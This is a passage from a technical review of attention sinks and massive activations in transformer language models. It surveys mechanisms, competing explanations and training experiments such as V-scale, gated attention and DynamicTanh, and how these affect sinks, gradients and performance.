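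A head in the first layer of Gemma 7B works in much the same way. Barbero and colleagues observed that it attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start-of-text token. Of the value vectors they plotted, the start token's was the shortest and the apostrophe's was the longest. The head therefore makes a large update after an apostrophe and almost none elsewhere. The head acts on the embeddings before any feed-forward block has run, so its sink can't depend on a massive activation. The start token is already constant because its embedding is the same in every text.

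### One constant key, read differently by each head

In later layers, massive activations supply the constant. After normalisation, a spike token in Llama 2 7B has magnitudes of about 55.1 and 32.5 in its two spike coordinates, with opposite signs, and almost nothing elsewhere. Let r₁ and r₂ be the rows of a head's key matrix that belong to these coordinates, with the gains of RMSNorm folded in. Up to an overall sign, the token's key is then

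k_s ≈ 55.1·r₁ − 32.5·r₂

Keys in this model have 128 dimensions, but a spike token's key must lie close to the plane that r₁ and r₂ span. Because the two magnitudes keep a nearly fixed ratio, the key lies close to a single line in that plane. Consistent with this, Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that sink keys typically occupy only one or two dimensions, while the queries and keys of ordinary tokens spread over many more. The spike token's value vector is a similar combination of two rows of the value matrix, so training can shorten it by adjusting those two rows, with little effect on the values of other tokens.

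A constant key has a useful consequence. If x is the normalised hidden state of the token that is attending, W_Q the head's query matrix and m the head's width, the sink's score is

s = (W_Qᵀx)·k_s / √m = w·x, where w = W_Q k_s / √m

The vector w is fixed for each head, so the sink's score is a linear readout of the token that is attending. A head can learn a w that gives a high score to most tokens and a low one to those for which it has work to do. (This leaves out rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys according to position and so makes the score depend on distance too.)

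All heads in a layer receive the same spike vector, but each has its own query and key matrices, so they need not all treat it as a sink. Shangwen Sun and colleagues compared a typical sink head with a typical non-sink head. In the sink head, the queries of ordinary tokens lay closer to the sink's key than to other keys. In the non-sink head, they were about equally close to both, so the spike token had no consistent advantage. This comparison used a two-dimensional projection that distorts distances, so it is more an illustration than a measurement. A better test was to train models with heads of different widths. The share of sink heads rose from 4.1% at width 8 to 46.0% at width 128, as one would expect if narrow heads have too few dimensions to keep the sink's key apart from the others.

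The sink's score need not be high in absolute terms. Mingjie Sun and colleagues averaged the scores over all heads in each layer of Llama 2 7B. From layer 3 onwards, many average scores between ordinary tokens were negative, while those of the two spike tokens were slightly positive, so much of the gap comes from the other scores being low. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) examines models that process sound and video and reports sink keys with lengths near zero. Setting only the most important dimension of these keys to zero largely removed the sinks. This would have changed little if a short key were enough for the sink's score to exceed the negative ones, so the queries must also align with that dimension.

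Barbero and colleagues credit Cancedda (2024) with showing that specific subspaces of the residual stream are responsible for creating sinks. Shi and colleagues cite the same work for the observation that the start token writes into a "dark subspace" and stays stable across layers. The subspace is dark in that the unembedding matrix gives its directions very little weight, so a signal there can steer attention without directly favouring any word, and it barely shows up in the logit lens. In terms of a shared format, this subspace would be a field reserved for coordination between blocks. The model would still have to erase its spikes before the end, because they would dominate the final normalisation even if they favoured no word themselves.

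### The constant that sinks add

A sink with a short value vector can still contribute most of a head's output. Suppose that the sink receives 96% of the head's attention and its value vector is a tenth as long as u, the average of the other tokens' value vectors. In units of u's length, the sink then contributes 0.96 × 0.1 = 0.096 and the other tokens contribute 0.04. Both contributions are small, but the sink's is more than twice as large.

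Mingjie Sun and colleagues measured this part of the output in Llama 2 7B. They gave the model the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", in which "Summer" and the first period are the spike tokens, and split the attention output at each token into the contribution from these two and the contribution from all the others. The spike tokens added nearly the same vector at every position, and this vector looked much the same for other texts. Their contribution therefore acts like a bias term, which the architecture doesn't include, and Sun and colleagues call it an implicit attention bias.

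The bias a·v_s is nearly constant only if both a and v_s are. Normalisation keeps v_s nearly constant, but nothing does the same for a, which changes from token to token in a head like the one that responds to apostrophes. The bias then keeps its direction but varies in strength. A later block could in principle use that strength to recover how much attention the head gave to the sink, so the bias would carry a little information about the text.

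### Competing accounts of what sinks are for

The simplest explanation for why training produces so many sinks is that most heads are specialised and have nothing useful to add at most tokens. Bondarenko and colleagues (2023) proposed that sinks help heads "do nothing", and Guo and colleagues (2024) described heads as active on some inputs and dormant on others. In *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025) summarise this view, describing sinks as a learned, data-dependent way to disable a head that isn't useful for the current text. The apostrophe head fits this view well, and Barbero and colleagues point out that it solves a real version of a toy task that Guo and colleagues had studied in theory. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) makes a stronger claim in its title, based on tasks that depend on a trigger.

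Barbero and colleagues accept that sinks switch heads off and ask why a model benefits from so much inactivity. Their answer is over-mixing. Attention replaces a token's vector with a mixture of vectors, and when many layers do this in sequence, different tokens can end up with nearly the same hidden state. They measure mixing by how much a small change to the embedding of token i affects the final hidden state of token j, and derive an upper bound:

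sensitivity ≤ C^L · (sum over all paths from i to j of the product of the attention weights along the path)

Here L is the number of layers and C limits how much any one layer can magnify a change. The weights are summed over heads, with an extra term for the residual connection. If 96% of a head's attention goes to the sink, 4% is left for the other tokens, and a path through two such heads has a weight of at most 0.16%. In this account, the first token is the ideal sink because it attends only to itself, so a change to any later token cannot reach it and spread from there.

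Barbero and colleagues used the bound to predict that larger models would have stronger sinks. They tested this on the Llama 3.1 models with 170 prompts, counting heads that gave the start token more than 80% of their attention on average, a much stricter threshold than the usual 30%.

| Model | Layers | Attention heads | Heads above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73.5% |
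| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78.3% |

The trend matches the prediction, but it doesn't distinguish between the accounts. A model with 16 times as many heads could have more specialised ones, each with less to do at any given token. The bound is also only an upper limit, so its growth with depth does not show that mixing would grow without the sinks.

A more direct test changed one word of a prompt for Gemma 7B, for instance from "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect on all the hidden states. The change stayed relatively contained with the start-of-text token in place, but without it attention was much smoother and the change spread much further. But Owen and colleagues found that Gemma models work badly without this token, so the extra mixing may be one symptom of a general breakdown.

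Barbero and colleagues measured such a breakdown in models of about 120 million parameters that they trained themselves. A model trained with the start token always in first position had a sink rate of 91% and a loss of 2.69 (lower is better). Removing the token at test time reduced the sink rate to 0.05% and raised the loss to 7.56. A model trained without a fixed start token had a sink rate of 65% at whatever token came first, and its loss was also about 2.7. Sinks therefore form with or without a special token, but a model trained to form them on the start token cannot move them to another token when the start token is removed.

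Shangwen Sun and colleagues propose instead that sinks help with short-range prediction. They observe that sink heads otherwise attend mainly to tokens near the query, and suggest that the sink lets these heads ignore distant text. To test this, they trained 7-billion-parameter models and varied which positions counted towards the training loss. If early positions do not count, the model never has to predict a token from a short context.

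| Positions that count | Perplexity | Sink rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 12.4 | 42.1% |
| 1 to 1,024 | 10.6 | 46.3% |
| 1 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 46.0% |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% |

Leaving out the first 1,023 positions cut the sink rate from 46.0% to 13.0% at the same perplexity. This result is a serious problem for the over-mixing account, which predicts more sinks when a model trains only on long contexts. It also limits any claim that sinks are necessary, because even if certain tasks require them, a model can predict text equally well with far fewer.

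The standard measure counts only attention to the first token, so it would miss sinks at other positions. A model that never has to predict anything at the first thousand positions could use many of those tokens as sinks without hurting its predictions. It is unclear whether the retrained models did this, but attention maps would show it.

The short-range account also has a problem, because a sink cannot make a head prefer near tokens to distant ones. The factor (1 − a) in the output formula applies equally to all the other tokens. The sink can only keep the head's output small until some token, near or far, has a score high enough to compete with it. If a head attends mostly to nearby tokens, its queries, keys and position encoding must be responsible. The sink stops such a head from averaging thousands of distant tokens when it finds no match. This is very close to the first account, applied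 to short-range heads.

The two groups also disagree about the effect of context length. Barbero and colleagues trained small models on 5 billion tokens each and found almost no sinks with contexts of 128 tokens and more as the context grew. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found almost the same sink rate for 256 positions as for 4,096. The amount of training could explain the difference. Sinks develop during training, and in the small models they developed faster with longer contexts. Sun's larger models trained on 100 billion tokens, which may have been enough for even the short-context model to reach the same sink rate as the others.

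A fourth account is geometric. *What Are You Sinking?* (Ruscio et al., 2025) argues that sinks give the model a stable coordinate system, with a fixed point for locating other tokens, and that the position encoding influences which kind of reference frame emerges. In slides on the work, Ruscio describes the tests. One treats attention as a graph with tokens as nodes and looks for star-shaped patterns. Another compares attention matrices during training with random matrices to determine when structure first appears, which is reportedly very early. Neither test singles out this account, since any strong sink looks like a star when drawn as a graph, and a mechanism for switching heads off could also emerge early. A better test would be to move the sink's key and see whether relations between the other tokens change as they would with a new reference point.

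The idea that sinks switch heads off has the best support of the four accounts, because researchers can observe it in individual heads. The over-mixing and short-range accounts are mainly proposals about why inactivity is useful, and the experiment with long contexts favours the second. The accounts are compatible, and different heads may use the same constant token for different purposes.

### Whether sinks carry content

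The hidden state of a first-token sink is nearly the same in every text, but the attention it receives varies with the attending token, through w·x, and with how well the other tokens match that token's query. Shangwen Sun and colleagues studied models with built-in gates on the attention output. They found that sinks largely vanished when each head or channel had a gate that depended on the current hidden state, and mostly survived when the gates were fixed. They infer that a sink acts as a gate whose setting depends on the prompt.

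A sink's constant state therefore doesn't make the whole mechanism non-semantic. The state and the amount of attention, a, would need separate tests. Replacing a spike token's massive activations with their averages does almost no harm, so the state passes the test for being non-semantic. The corresponding test for the amount would fix a at its average in every head. The apostrophe head would then have the same output strength at every token and could no longer function.

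*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* describes a classifier that uses attention to sinks to detect when a model is making things up. The classifier relied mainly on sinks with long value vectors, although it received only attention weights as input. Sink attention therefore correlates with the reliability of an answer, but this doesn't show that the model itself uses the correlation. The result also shows that some sinks have value vectors too long for attention to them to leave a head with almost no output.

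Zhang and colleagues propose a function for such sinks, which they call "catch, tag, release". A sink attracts the attention of a group of tokens (catch), its value vector adds the same component to all of them (tag), and later layers use that component to distinguish the group from other tokens (release). Their theoretical example is a two-layer model that averages only the numbers after a separator. Each number x enters as the vector (x, −1) and the separator as (0, −s), where s is very large. In the first layer, every token after the separator attends almost entirely to it and receives the vector (0, s). Tokens before the separator cannot attend to it, and their second coordinate ends up at zero, as does the separator's. The second layer attends to tokens with a large second coordinate, so for the sequence 7, 9, separator, 2, 4 it averages 2 and 4 and returns 3. The sink in this model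 has a huge value vector, whereas a head that uses a sink to do almost nothing needs the sink's value vector to be close to zero.

The theorem shows that a given set of weights solves the task. On its own, this establishes that tagging is sufficient, although the paper's abstract says that such tasks require it. The evidence from trained models comes from Phi-3 Medium, where one head in layer 3 had two sinks. The head's outputs formed two clusters, depending on which sink a token had attended to, and the inputs to the feed-forward block in layer 17 were grouped similarly. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the model uses the tags, but the clusters could persist in the residual stream even if no later block used them.

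They also removed half of the model's weights with three different compression methods. Two of the methods destroyed certain sinks, while the third was designed to preserve the low-rank part of the weights that produces the sinks. All three compressed models performed similarly on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, when the prompt contained no worked examples. With up to five examples, the model that kept its sinks improved more than the other two, one of which did not improve at all. This fits the idea that tags help to separate one example from the next, but the methods also differ in many other ways, any of which could explain the gap.

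Zhang and colleagues apply this account only to sinks that appear later in the text, at places that depend on the prompt. They accept that the sink at the first token behaves like a bias. A revised version, *Attention Sinks*, reports that probes can read meaningful properties from the tags, such as whether a statement is true, and that the mechanism involves more heads in reasoning models. If these results hold up, tags don't meet the first criterion for a non-semantic signal, because they vary with what the text says. Wong, Zhang and colleagues, in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, also describe a class of later sinks that they consider fundamentally different from the one at the start token.

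One way to tell the two functions apart is to measure the length of the sink's value vector. Fesser and colleagues did this in image transformers and found two distinct groups of sinks in the largest DINOv2 model. Most sinks in early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth as long as normal. Those in deeper layers had value vectors of normal length and added nearly the same vector to every token that attended to them, which Fesser and colleagues call broadcasting.

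Interventions confirmed the difference. For sinks in the first group, setting the value vector to zero had little effect, but replacing it with an ordinary token's did damage. For the second group, removing the sink's contribution did damage, and using another sink's value vector did much less harm than using an ordinary token's. The last result suggests much of what a broadcasting sink sends out is common to sinks in general, so it would also be partly constant. Image transformers let every token attend to every other, so the proportions may differ in language models.

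Recent experiments have also put content into sinks deliberately. *SinkTrack* (2026) injects information from the context into the start token. This changed the token's value vectors, but later tokens continued to attend to it throughout the generated text, and the model kept its usual attention patterns. The study of audio and video models also reports consistent gains from adding information to sink tokens. Such gains are plausible because sinks receive so much attention that any change in v_s reaches nearly every later token through many heads. These experiments show that sinks can carry content, but not that models normally use them that way.

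The same study also found that removing the main dimensions of the sink keys lowered scores on two benchmarks, and concluded that the keys carry functional information. But a constant key would produce the same result, because removing it stops every head that uses it from controlling the strength of its output. Some types of model depend on this control less than others. Diffusion language models generate text by refining all positions over several steps, and every token can attend to every other. *Sink-Aware Pruning* reports that sinks in these models move, appear and disappear between steps, and that masking the strongest ones reduces performance only slightly.

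## Removing each signal in training, and what that shows about cause

In most trained models, the tokens with massive activations are also attention sinks. The massive activations may cause the sinks, the sinks may cause the massive activations, or training may produce the two independently.

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found strong evidence that sinks depend on massive activations. In the trained Llama 3 8B, they removed what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the start-of-text token. That token's hidden state is normally a hundred or more times as long as the others. After the removal it stayed within a factor of two of them, and the sinks disappeared. Before, 85 to 100% of the heads in a layer had given the start token at least 30% of their attention on average. Afterwards, no head in any layer did. (The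 removal also prevented the usual drop in the entropy of the hidden states, which bears on whether models compute in stages.)

In two Pythia models, massive activations and attention sinks both emerged around training step 1,000 of 143,000. This timing is too coarse to show which came first.

Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, raise an objection to experiments that edit a finished model. Such edits usually change both the size and the direction of a hidden state, but attention blocks use only the direction. The edit to Llama 3 8B therefore deprives its heads of the nearly constant vector that normalisation makes from a spike. The experiment shows that these heads' attention to the start token depends on that vector, but not that a head needs a massive activation to have a sink.

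### Training models without one or the other

Finding out what models need requires training them differently. Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one setting at a time. The baseline has 32 attention heads per layer, each of width 128.

| Change to the baseline | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
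| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich normalisation | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich normalisation, QK variant | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate per channel, set by the hidden state | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Gate per channel, fixed | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Gate set by position only | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| 32 heads of width 8 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
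| 512 heads of width 8 | 10.7 | 11.0% | 1,205 |
| Loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Loss only at positions 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |

Sandwich normalisation applies a second RMSNorm to each block's output before it is added to the residual stream. With this change, the largest activation fell to about a seventh of its former size, while the sink rate hardly changed.

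In the QK variant, only the queries and keys come from a normalised input, and the largest activation fell to 92. Shangwen Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations exist mainly to influence queries and keys. But the unnormalised values could also explain the drop. Without normalisation, a spike enters the sink's value vector at full size, and a sink with a huge value vector cannot keep a head's output small. Training would then tend to suppress spikes, whatever their function.

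DynamicTanh replaces normalisation with a function that multiplies each coordinate separately by a learned constant and squashes the result to between −1 and 1. Under RMSNorm, the 30 in the vector (3, 4, 30, 0) shrinks the first two coordinates to about a sixth of the size they would have if the 30 were 0. Under DynamicTanh, the 30 becomes a value near 1 and has no effect on the other coordinates. The model trained this way had no activation above 153, but it had more sinks than the baseline, and its heads still used the first token as a fixed reference point.

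The DynamicTanh run is better evidence than the two with sandwich normalisation, because a spike can build a constant key in the usual way without reaching the thousands. If both spikes in Llama 2 7B were 20 times smaller, they would still make up 99% of the token's squared length, and the normalised vector would be almost the same. A largest activation of 520, or even 92, may therefore be enough, depending on how large the ordinary coordinates are, which we can't tell from the largest activation alone. This doubt doesn't apply to DynamicTanh, because it doesn't divide by a common length.

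Normalising the outputs does not guarantee small activations either. Gemma 3 also uses that design, yet Owen and colleagues found values in it large enough to overflow a 16-bit number. The output normalisation ends by multiplying each coordinate by a learned gain, and a large enough gain can scale the output back up to any size.

In the long-context runs, by contrast, when the loss covered only positions 1,024 to 4,096, the largest activation rose tenfold while the sink rate fell to 13.0%. This is weaker evidence that the two signals can occur separately, because the massive activations may belong to sinks at later positions, which the sink rate misses.

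Other settings also changed the two signals by different amounts or in opposite directions. Removing weight decay, which keeps weights small, raised the largest activation to 12,275 but lowered the sink rate to 33.8% and worsened perplexity to 10.4. Training on 200 billion tokens instead of 100 billion raised the sink rate to 63.3%, halved the largest activation to 1,848, and improved perplexity to 9.5. Shangwen Sun and colleagues explain part of this by saturation, meaning that once a spike dominates the normalised vector, making it larger adds almost nothing to the sink.

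They also replaced the feed-forward block whose quadratic form amplifies the spike in Llama 2 7B. Massive activations and sinks survived every replacement:

| Feed-forward design | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| GeLU, an older design without the product | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| A single linear layer | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
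| More attention blocks instead | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |

With the last two designs, the large values built up gradually over many layers. The amplifier therefore determines how abruptly a spike forms and how large it gets, but training can produce a spike without it.

### How a model comes to depend on a route it did not need

Deleting a spike from Llama 3 8B is a different experiment from training a model that never forms one, because deletion removes something the existing weights had adapted to. During training, each head's query matrix develops alongside the key that the spike supplies, until most queries score high against that key. After the deletion, the start token has a different key that these queries don't match, and its share of the attention can drop from nearly all to almost nothing. The head isn't trained further, so it can't adapt to another key.

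When a model trains without spikes, its queries adapt to whatever else distinguishes the first token, such as the constant embedding of a start token or the absence of information mixed in from other tokens. The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B shows that sinks without spikes also occur in ordinary models.

Fine-tuning can also partly reverse a model's dependence. In the masking experiment by Shi and colleagues, it restored much of the accuracy that Qwen3 4B had lost.

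These results don't explain why ordinary training produces such extreme values. If a first token can serve as a sink without them, and blocks don't use a vector's length, then raising an activation from 100 to 3,000 does little to help the forward computation.

### Gradients that return to the sink

Chen and colleagues look for the answer in the backward pass, the part of training that works out how to change the weights. The backward pass starts at the loss and moves back towards the embeddings, computing a gradient for each vector in the network. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the vector would raise the loss fastest, and how fast the loss would rise.

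Attention carries them along the same connections as it carries content. Let a_ts be the weight that token t gives to token s in one head, and g_t the gradient at the head's result for token t. Since that result is a weighted sum of value vectors, the gradient at the value vector of token s is

gradient(v_s) = a_ss·g_s + … + a_Ts·g_T

where T is the last position. Every token that attends to s sends back a share of its gradient in proportion to its attention. In a text of 2,048 tokens, a sink that receives 60% of each token's attention collects weights that add up to about 1,229. The other tokens collect about 0.4 each on average. Chen and colleagues call the resulting concentration a gradient sink.

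How large the summed gradient becomes depends on whether its parts agree. Their first theorem splits each gradient into a common part μ and a random part with mean zero and an expected squared length of at most σ². The random parts of two different tokens may be correlated, with an expected dot product between −ρ and ρ. Write M for the sum of the attention weights that s receives and S for the sum of their squares. For given attention weights, the expected squared length of the gradient then satisfies

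M²‖μ‖² ≤ E‖gradient(v_s)‖² ≤ M²‖μ‖² + σ²S + ρ(M² − S)

The common parts add up in full, so their contribution grows with M. Uncorrelated random parts largely cancel, so their contribution grows only with the square root of S. In the example, M is about 1,229 and the square root of S is about 27, so the sink's gradient is between 27 and 1,229 times as large as a single token's. The lower bound is uninformative if the common part is zero.

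Chen and colleagues measured the effect by comparing the gradient at the first token's normalised attention input with the average over the next 31 tokens. They did this in small models of their own and in Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4 9B. Within each model, the median ratio over layers was typically between 10 and 100. For the released models, they computed the gradients after training had ended, so these figures are only indirect evidence of what happened during training. In their own 1-billion-parameter model, the excess gradient came through the keys and especially the values. The first token's query receives no gradient, because a token that can attend only to itself gets the same result from any query.

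The second theorem concerns what RMSNorm does to a gradient on its way back to the residual stream. For a hidden state x with normalised version y and gains γ,

‖gradient(x)‖ ≤ (largest |γᵢ| / RMS(x)) · ‖gradient(y)‖

where gradient(x) covers only the part that passes through the normalisation. Doubling the size of the hidden state halves the limit on what passes through. The reason is that a small change of fixed size turns a long vector less than a short one, and only the direction affects the block. A spike token in Llama 2 7B with a root mean square of 47.6 has a limit about 240 times lower than an ordinary token at 0.2.

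A massive activation therefore limits how much of the gradient concentrated at a sink reaches the earlier layers. In models with 0.1 and 1 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues found that gradients inside the attention block were amplified most at the tokens with the largest activations. RMSNorm also shrank the gradients most at those tokens, so the total gradient in the residual stream was usually about as large before the block as after it.

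The theorems show that a large activation would reduce the gradient, but not that training must produce one, since gradient descent changes weights to lower the loss, not to shrink gradients. Geometry may explain why large activations form anyway. Lengthening RMSNorm's input x leaves its output y unchanged, so the gradient that returns through RMSNorm is perpendicular to x, and a step in a perpendicular direction makes x longer. Strong gradients would then lengthen a hidden state until its length weakened them. This is only a rough argument, because training changes weights rather than hidden states and the skip connection carries its own gradient.

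### V-scale and its backward-only control

If massive activations are a response to these gradients, weakening the gradients by other means should shrink the activations and leave the sinks in place. Chen and colleagues tested this with V-scale, which replaces every value vector v by

v · ‖v‖² / (‖v‖² + C)

where C is a positive number that each head learns. Long value vectors pass through almost unchanged and short ones shrink. Sinks typically have short value vectors, so V-scale affects them most. If ‖v‖² is a ninth of C, the vector shrinks to a tenth of its length. The gradient shrinks to a tenth as well, except for its component along v, which shrinks to 28%.

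V-scale also changes the forward pass, which could itself affect activations. To rule this out, the control uses the original value vectors in the forward pass but computes gradients as if V-scale were applied.

In a model with 0.3 billion parameters, V-scale cut the median gradient ratio from about 40 to 5.6. Sinks stayed strong and grew slightly in several layers, while the norm of the first token's hidden states fell sharply. The feed-forward blocks' outputs at that token shrank most, although V-scale doesn't act on them directly. A 1-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. The backward-only control, tested at 0.3 billion parameters, reduced massive activations about as much as full V-scale and kept substantial sinks.

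The control is informative because its forward computation has the same form as an ordinary Llama model's. Shangwen Sun and colleagues always changed the architecture or the training objective when they separated the two signals, so the new design itself may have made spikes useless. The control keeps the design in which Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that sinks depend on spikes, and most of the spike was still dispensable. However, the activations only shrank, and a much smaller spike may still fix the direction of the sink's key.

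These results suggest that attention sinks and massive activations each help cause the other, but at different times. During training, the sinks draw gradients to the sink token, and those gradients enlarge its activations. In the finished model, the attention heads rely on the vector that those activations produce.

The long-context runs do not fit this account well. They had far fewer sinks than the baseline, so their gradient sinks should have been weaker and their activations smaller. But the largest activation exceeded the baseline's in all of them, nearly twofold in one run and tenfold in another. Sinks at later positions or a few heads that return unusually strong gradients could explain this. Measuring the gradient at each token in those models would help to test these explanations. Chen and colleagues accept that the optimiser, the data and numerical precision may also influence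 the size of the activations, and the run without weight decay supports a role for the optimiser.

V-scale slightly lowered the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on two standard tests, from 51.6% to 51.3% on HellaSwag and from 54.2% to 53.3% on WinoGrande, but raised it substantially on two others. On a task that hides several facts in a long text and asks for one of them, accuracy rose from 65.0% to 71.6% at 2,048 tokens and from 48.3% to 62.0% at 8,192. The smaller range of values also helps when a model runs with coarse 8-bit numbers. With a single fixed range per tensor, the baseline's retrieval accuracy dropped to almost zero, while the V-scale model kept much of its retrieval ability.

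### Giving heads a constant or a switch of their own

Researchers can also test what a signal does by building its supposed function into the architecture and checking whether the signal still appears. In 2024, Mingjie Sun and colleagues gave every attention head in GPT-2 an extra learned key k′ and value v′ that belong to no token, so a query can attend to this pair as it would to a sink. This model had no massive activations and performed as well as standard GPT-2. A third model, with a sink token added to the start of each text, still developed massive activations.

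An extra token still has to pass through the layers and develop a suitable key in each one, whereas k′ and v′ are suitable from the start. The result also fits the gradient account, because gradients that reach k′ and v′ change parameters directly and don't push any token's hidden state to change. GPT-2 is a small model with an old design, so the experiment is mainly of historical interest.

The gpt-oss models, which OpenAI released in 2025, use a slimmer version. Each head learns one extra score b, which takes part in the softmax but has no value vector:

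aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(b) + exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_t))

With the extra score b, the weights on the tokens no longer have to sum to one. If b is 0 and a thousand tokens all have a score of −10, the tokens receive about 4% of the weight in total and the head adds almost nothing. Although b is the same for every text, the head's output still varies with the text because the token scores do. The head can therefore add almost nothing without a sink, but it may still use one. These models had the extra score throughout training, so measuring how many sinks or massive activations it prevents would require a matched model trained without it.

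Gated attention gives the head an explicit switch. After the softmax has produced the weighted average of value vectors, the model multiplies it by numbers between 0 and 1 that it computes from the attending token's hidden state. Qiu and colleagues tested variants of this in 2025 on a model with 15 billion parameters. Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, reprint the results:

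| Gate | Attention to the first token | Largest activation, average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| On the attention output, separate for each head | 4.8% | 94 |
| On the attention output, shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 |
| On the value vectors only | 29.7% | 125 |
| Independent of the input | 36.4% | 471 |

Shangwen Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in their 7-billion-parameter runs, where one gate shared by all heads left a sink rate of 31.2% and a largest activation of 316. This agreement between independent groups is good evidence that sinks act as a switch that each head sets for each token.

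The gate on the value vectors had an effect similar to V-scale's. It reduced the largest activation by a factor of eight, but much of the sink remained. This gate acts on the path that carries most of the gradient back.

Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, connect gating with gradient sinks directly. A gate on the attention output also multiplies the gradient that comes back through it. If Γ_t holds the gate values at token t and δ_t is the gradient that arrives from above, then

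gradient(v_s) = a_ss·Γ_s·δ_s + … + a_Ts·Γ_T·δ_T

Since no gate value exceeds 1, the gate can only weaken the gradient each token sends back, even if attention stays the same. To isolate this effect, Kim and colleagues took a trained 1-billion-parameter Qwen model, fixed its attention weights and arriving gradients, and computed the first token's gradient with and without the gate. The gate strongly reduced this gradient in every layer.

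They also trained matched pairs of models with the Pythia architecture, one with gating and one without. At 410 million parameters, gating cut average attention to the first token from 8.4% to 1.3%, the value-gradient ratio from 25.4 to 5.7, and the largest activation, averaged over layers, from 320 to 67. At 2.8 billion parameters, it cut attention to the first token from 14.7% to 1.1% and the value-gradient ratio from 28.2 to 4.3. In the Qwen model, the largest activation anywhere was 17,536 without the gate and 378 with it.

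The gate weakens sinks and gradients together, so these comparisons cannot show which change made the activations shrink. V-scale is better suited to that question because it leaves the sinks in place.

Gated models may still prefer certain tokens as sinks while relying on them less. When Kim and colleagues inserted an end-of-text marker three quarters of the way through a passage, it was the strongest sink in 95% of cases without the gate and in 99% with it. Its share of attention was 23.7% without the gate and 8.6% with it.

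Rizwan and colleagues found a weaker effect in much smaller models, with about one million parameters and eight layers. The gate halved the largest activation, from 75 to 36, but attention to the first token fell only from 31.6% to 26.1%. Three baseline runs that differed only in their random seed gave 45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5%, so this drop is little evidence that the gate reduced attention to the first token. The gates also stayed mostly open, with an average value of 0.69, compared with 0.12 in the 15-billion-parameter model. A sink remained as useful as before in heads that never learned to close their gates.

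The same study has a clearer result about the training objective. The ungated model gave 31.6% of its attention to the first token when the loss covered every position, but only 4.9%, with almost no variation between seeds, when the loss covered just the answer to a final question. The largest activation fell from 75 to 26. Accuracy was 32% and 33% respectively, not far above the 25% that a model would get by repeating any candidate answer in the text, so these models had barely learned the task. Still, as in the long-context runs, the positions at which a model had to make predictions strongly affected whether it formed sinks.

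### Artifact or functional necessity

Shangwen Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations and sinks occur together because of incidental features of standard designs, and that designers can suppress either one without measurable loss. Qiu and colleagues (2026) disagree. In the subtitle of *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, they call "outlier-driven rescaling" essential for transformer training. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* makes a similar claim about sinks.

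Much of the disagreement about sinks comes from differences in what each design holds fixed. A proof about plain softmax attention does not apply to a model with gates, and the gating experiments do not show that an ungated model could handle every task without sinks. Heads seem to need some way to reduce their output when nothing in the context is relevant. Fixed gates don't provide this, and the models that had them kept their sinks. The long-context runs suggest that this need is weaker in some training regimes, though those models may have sinks that the standard measure misses.

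The evidence that massive activations are necessary is weaker. Models with DynamicTanh had many sinks without massive activations, and their perplexity was slightly better than the baseline's. Chen and colleagues argue that large activations stabilise gradients. If they do, V-scale, gates and perhaps output normalisation can do the same. It is fair to call massive activations an artifact if that means a different design would avoid them, but that doesn't show that they are useless in models that have them.

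The claim that suppression does no harm rests on perplexity, which the team measured on sentences from a web corpus. Of the changes in their first table, only narrow heads and the loss restricted to positions 2,048 to 4,096 clearly raised perplexity. Narrow heads raised it from 10.1 to 11.3, but they also reduce what attention can compute, so the rise can't be attributed to the loss of sinks alone. With 512 narrow heads to make up for the lost width, perplexity was 10.7.

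Gating has so far improved model performance. In the 410-million-parameter pair, it lowered perplexity on WikiText from 29.5 to 28.0 and raised average accuracy over eight tests from 45.0% to 46.1%, even though Kim and colleagues had narrowed the feed-forward blocks to offset the gate's extra parameters. In the experiments of Qiu and colleagues, the gated model scored 58.8 and the ungated model 31.7 on RULER, a test of long-context abilities, at 128,000 tokens.

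Models that perform almost equally on ordinary text can differ that much at long range, as the V-scale results also show. The sandwich and DynamicTanh models might therefore be better or worse than the baseline in ways that perplexity on short passages would miss. A retrieval test at several thousand tokens would be a simple way to find out.

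## Outlier dimensions: coordinates that are large at most tokens

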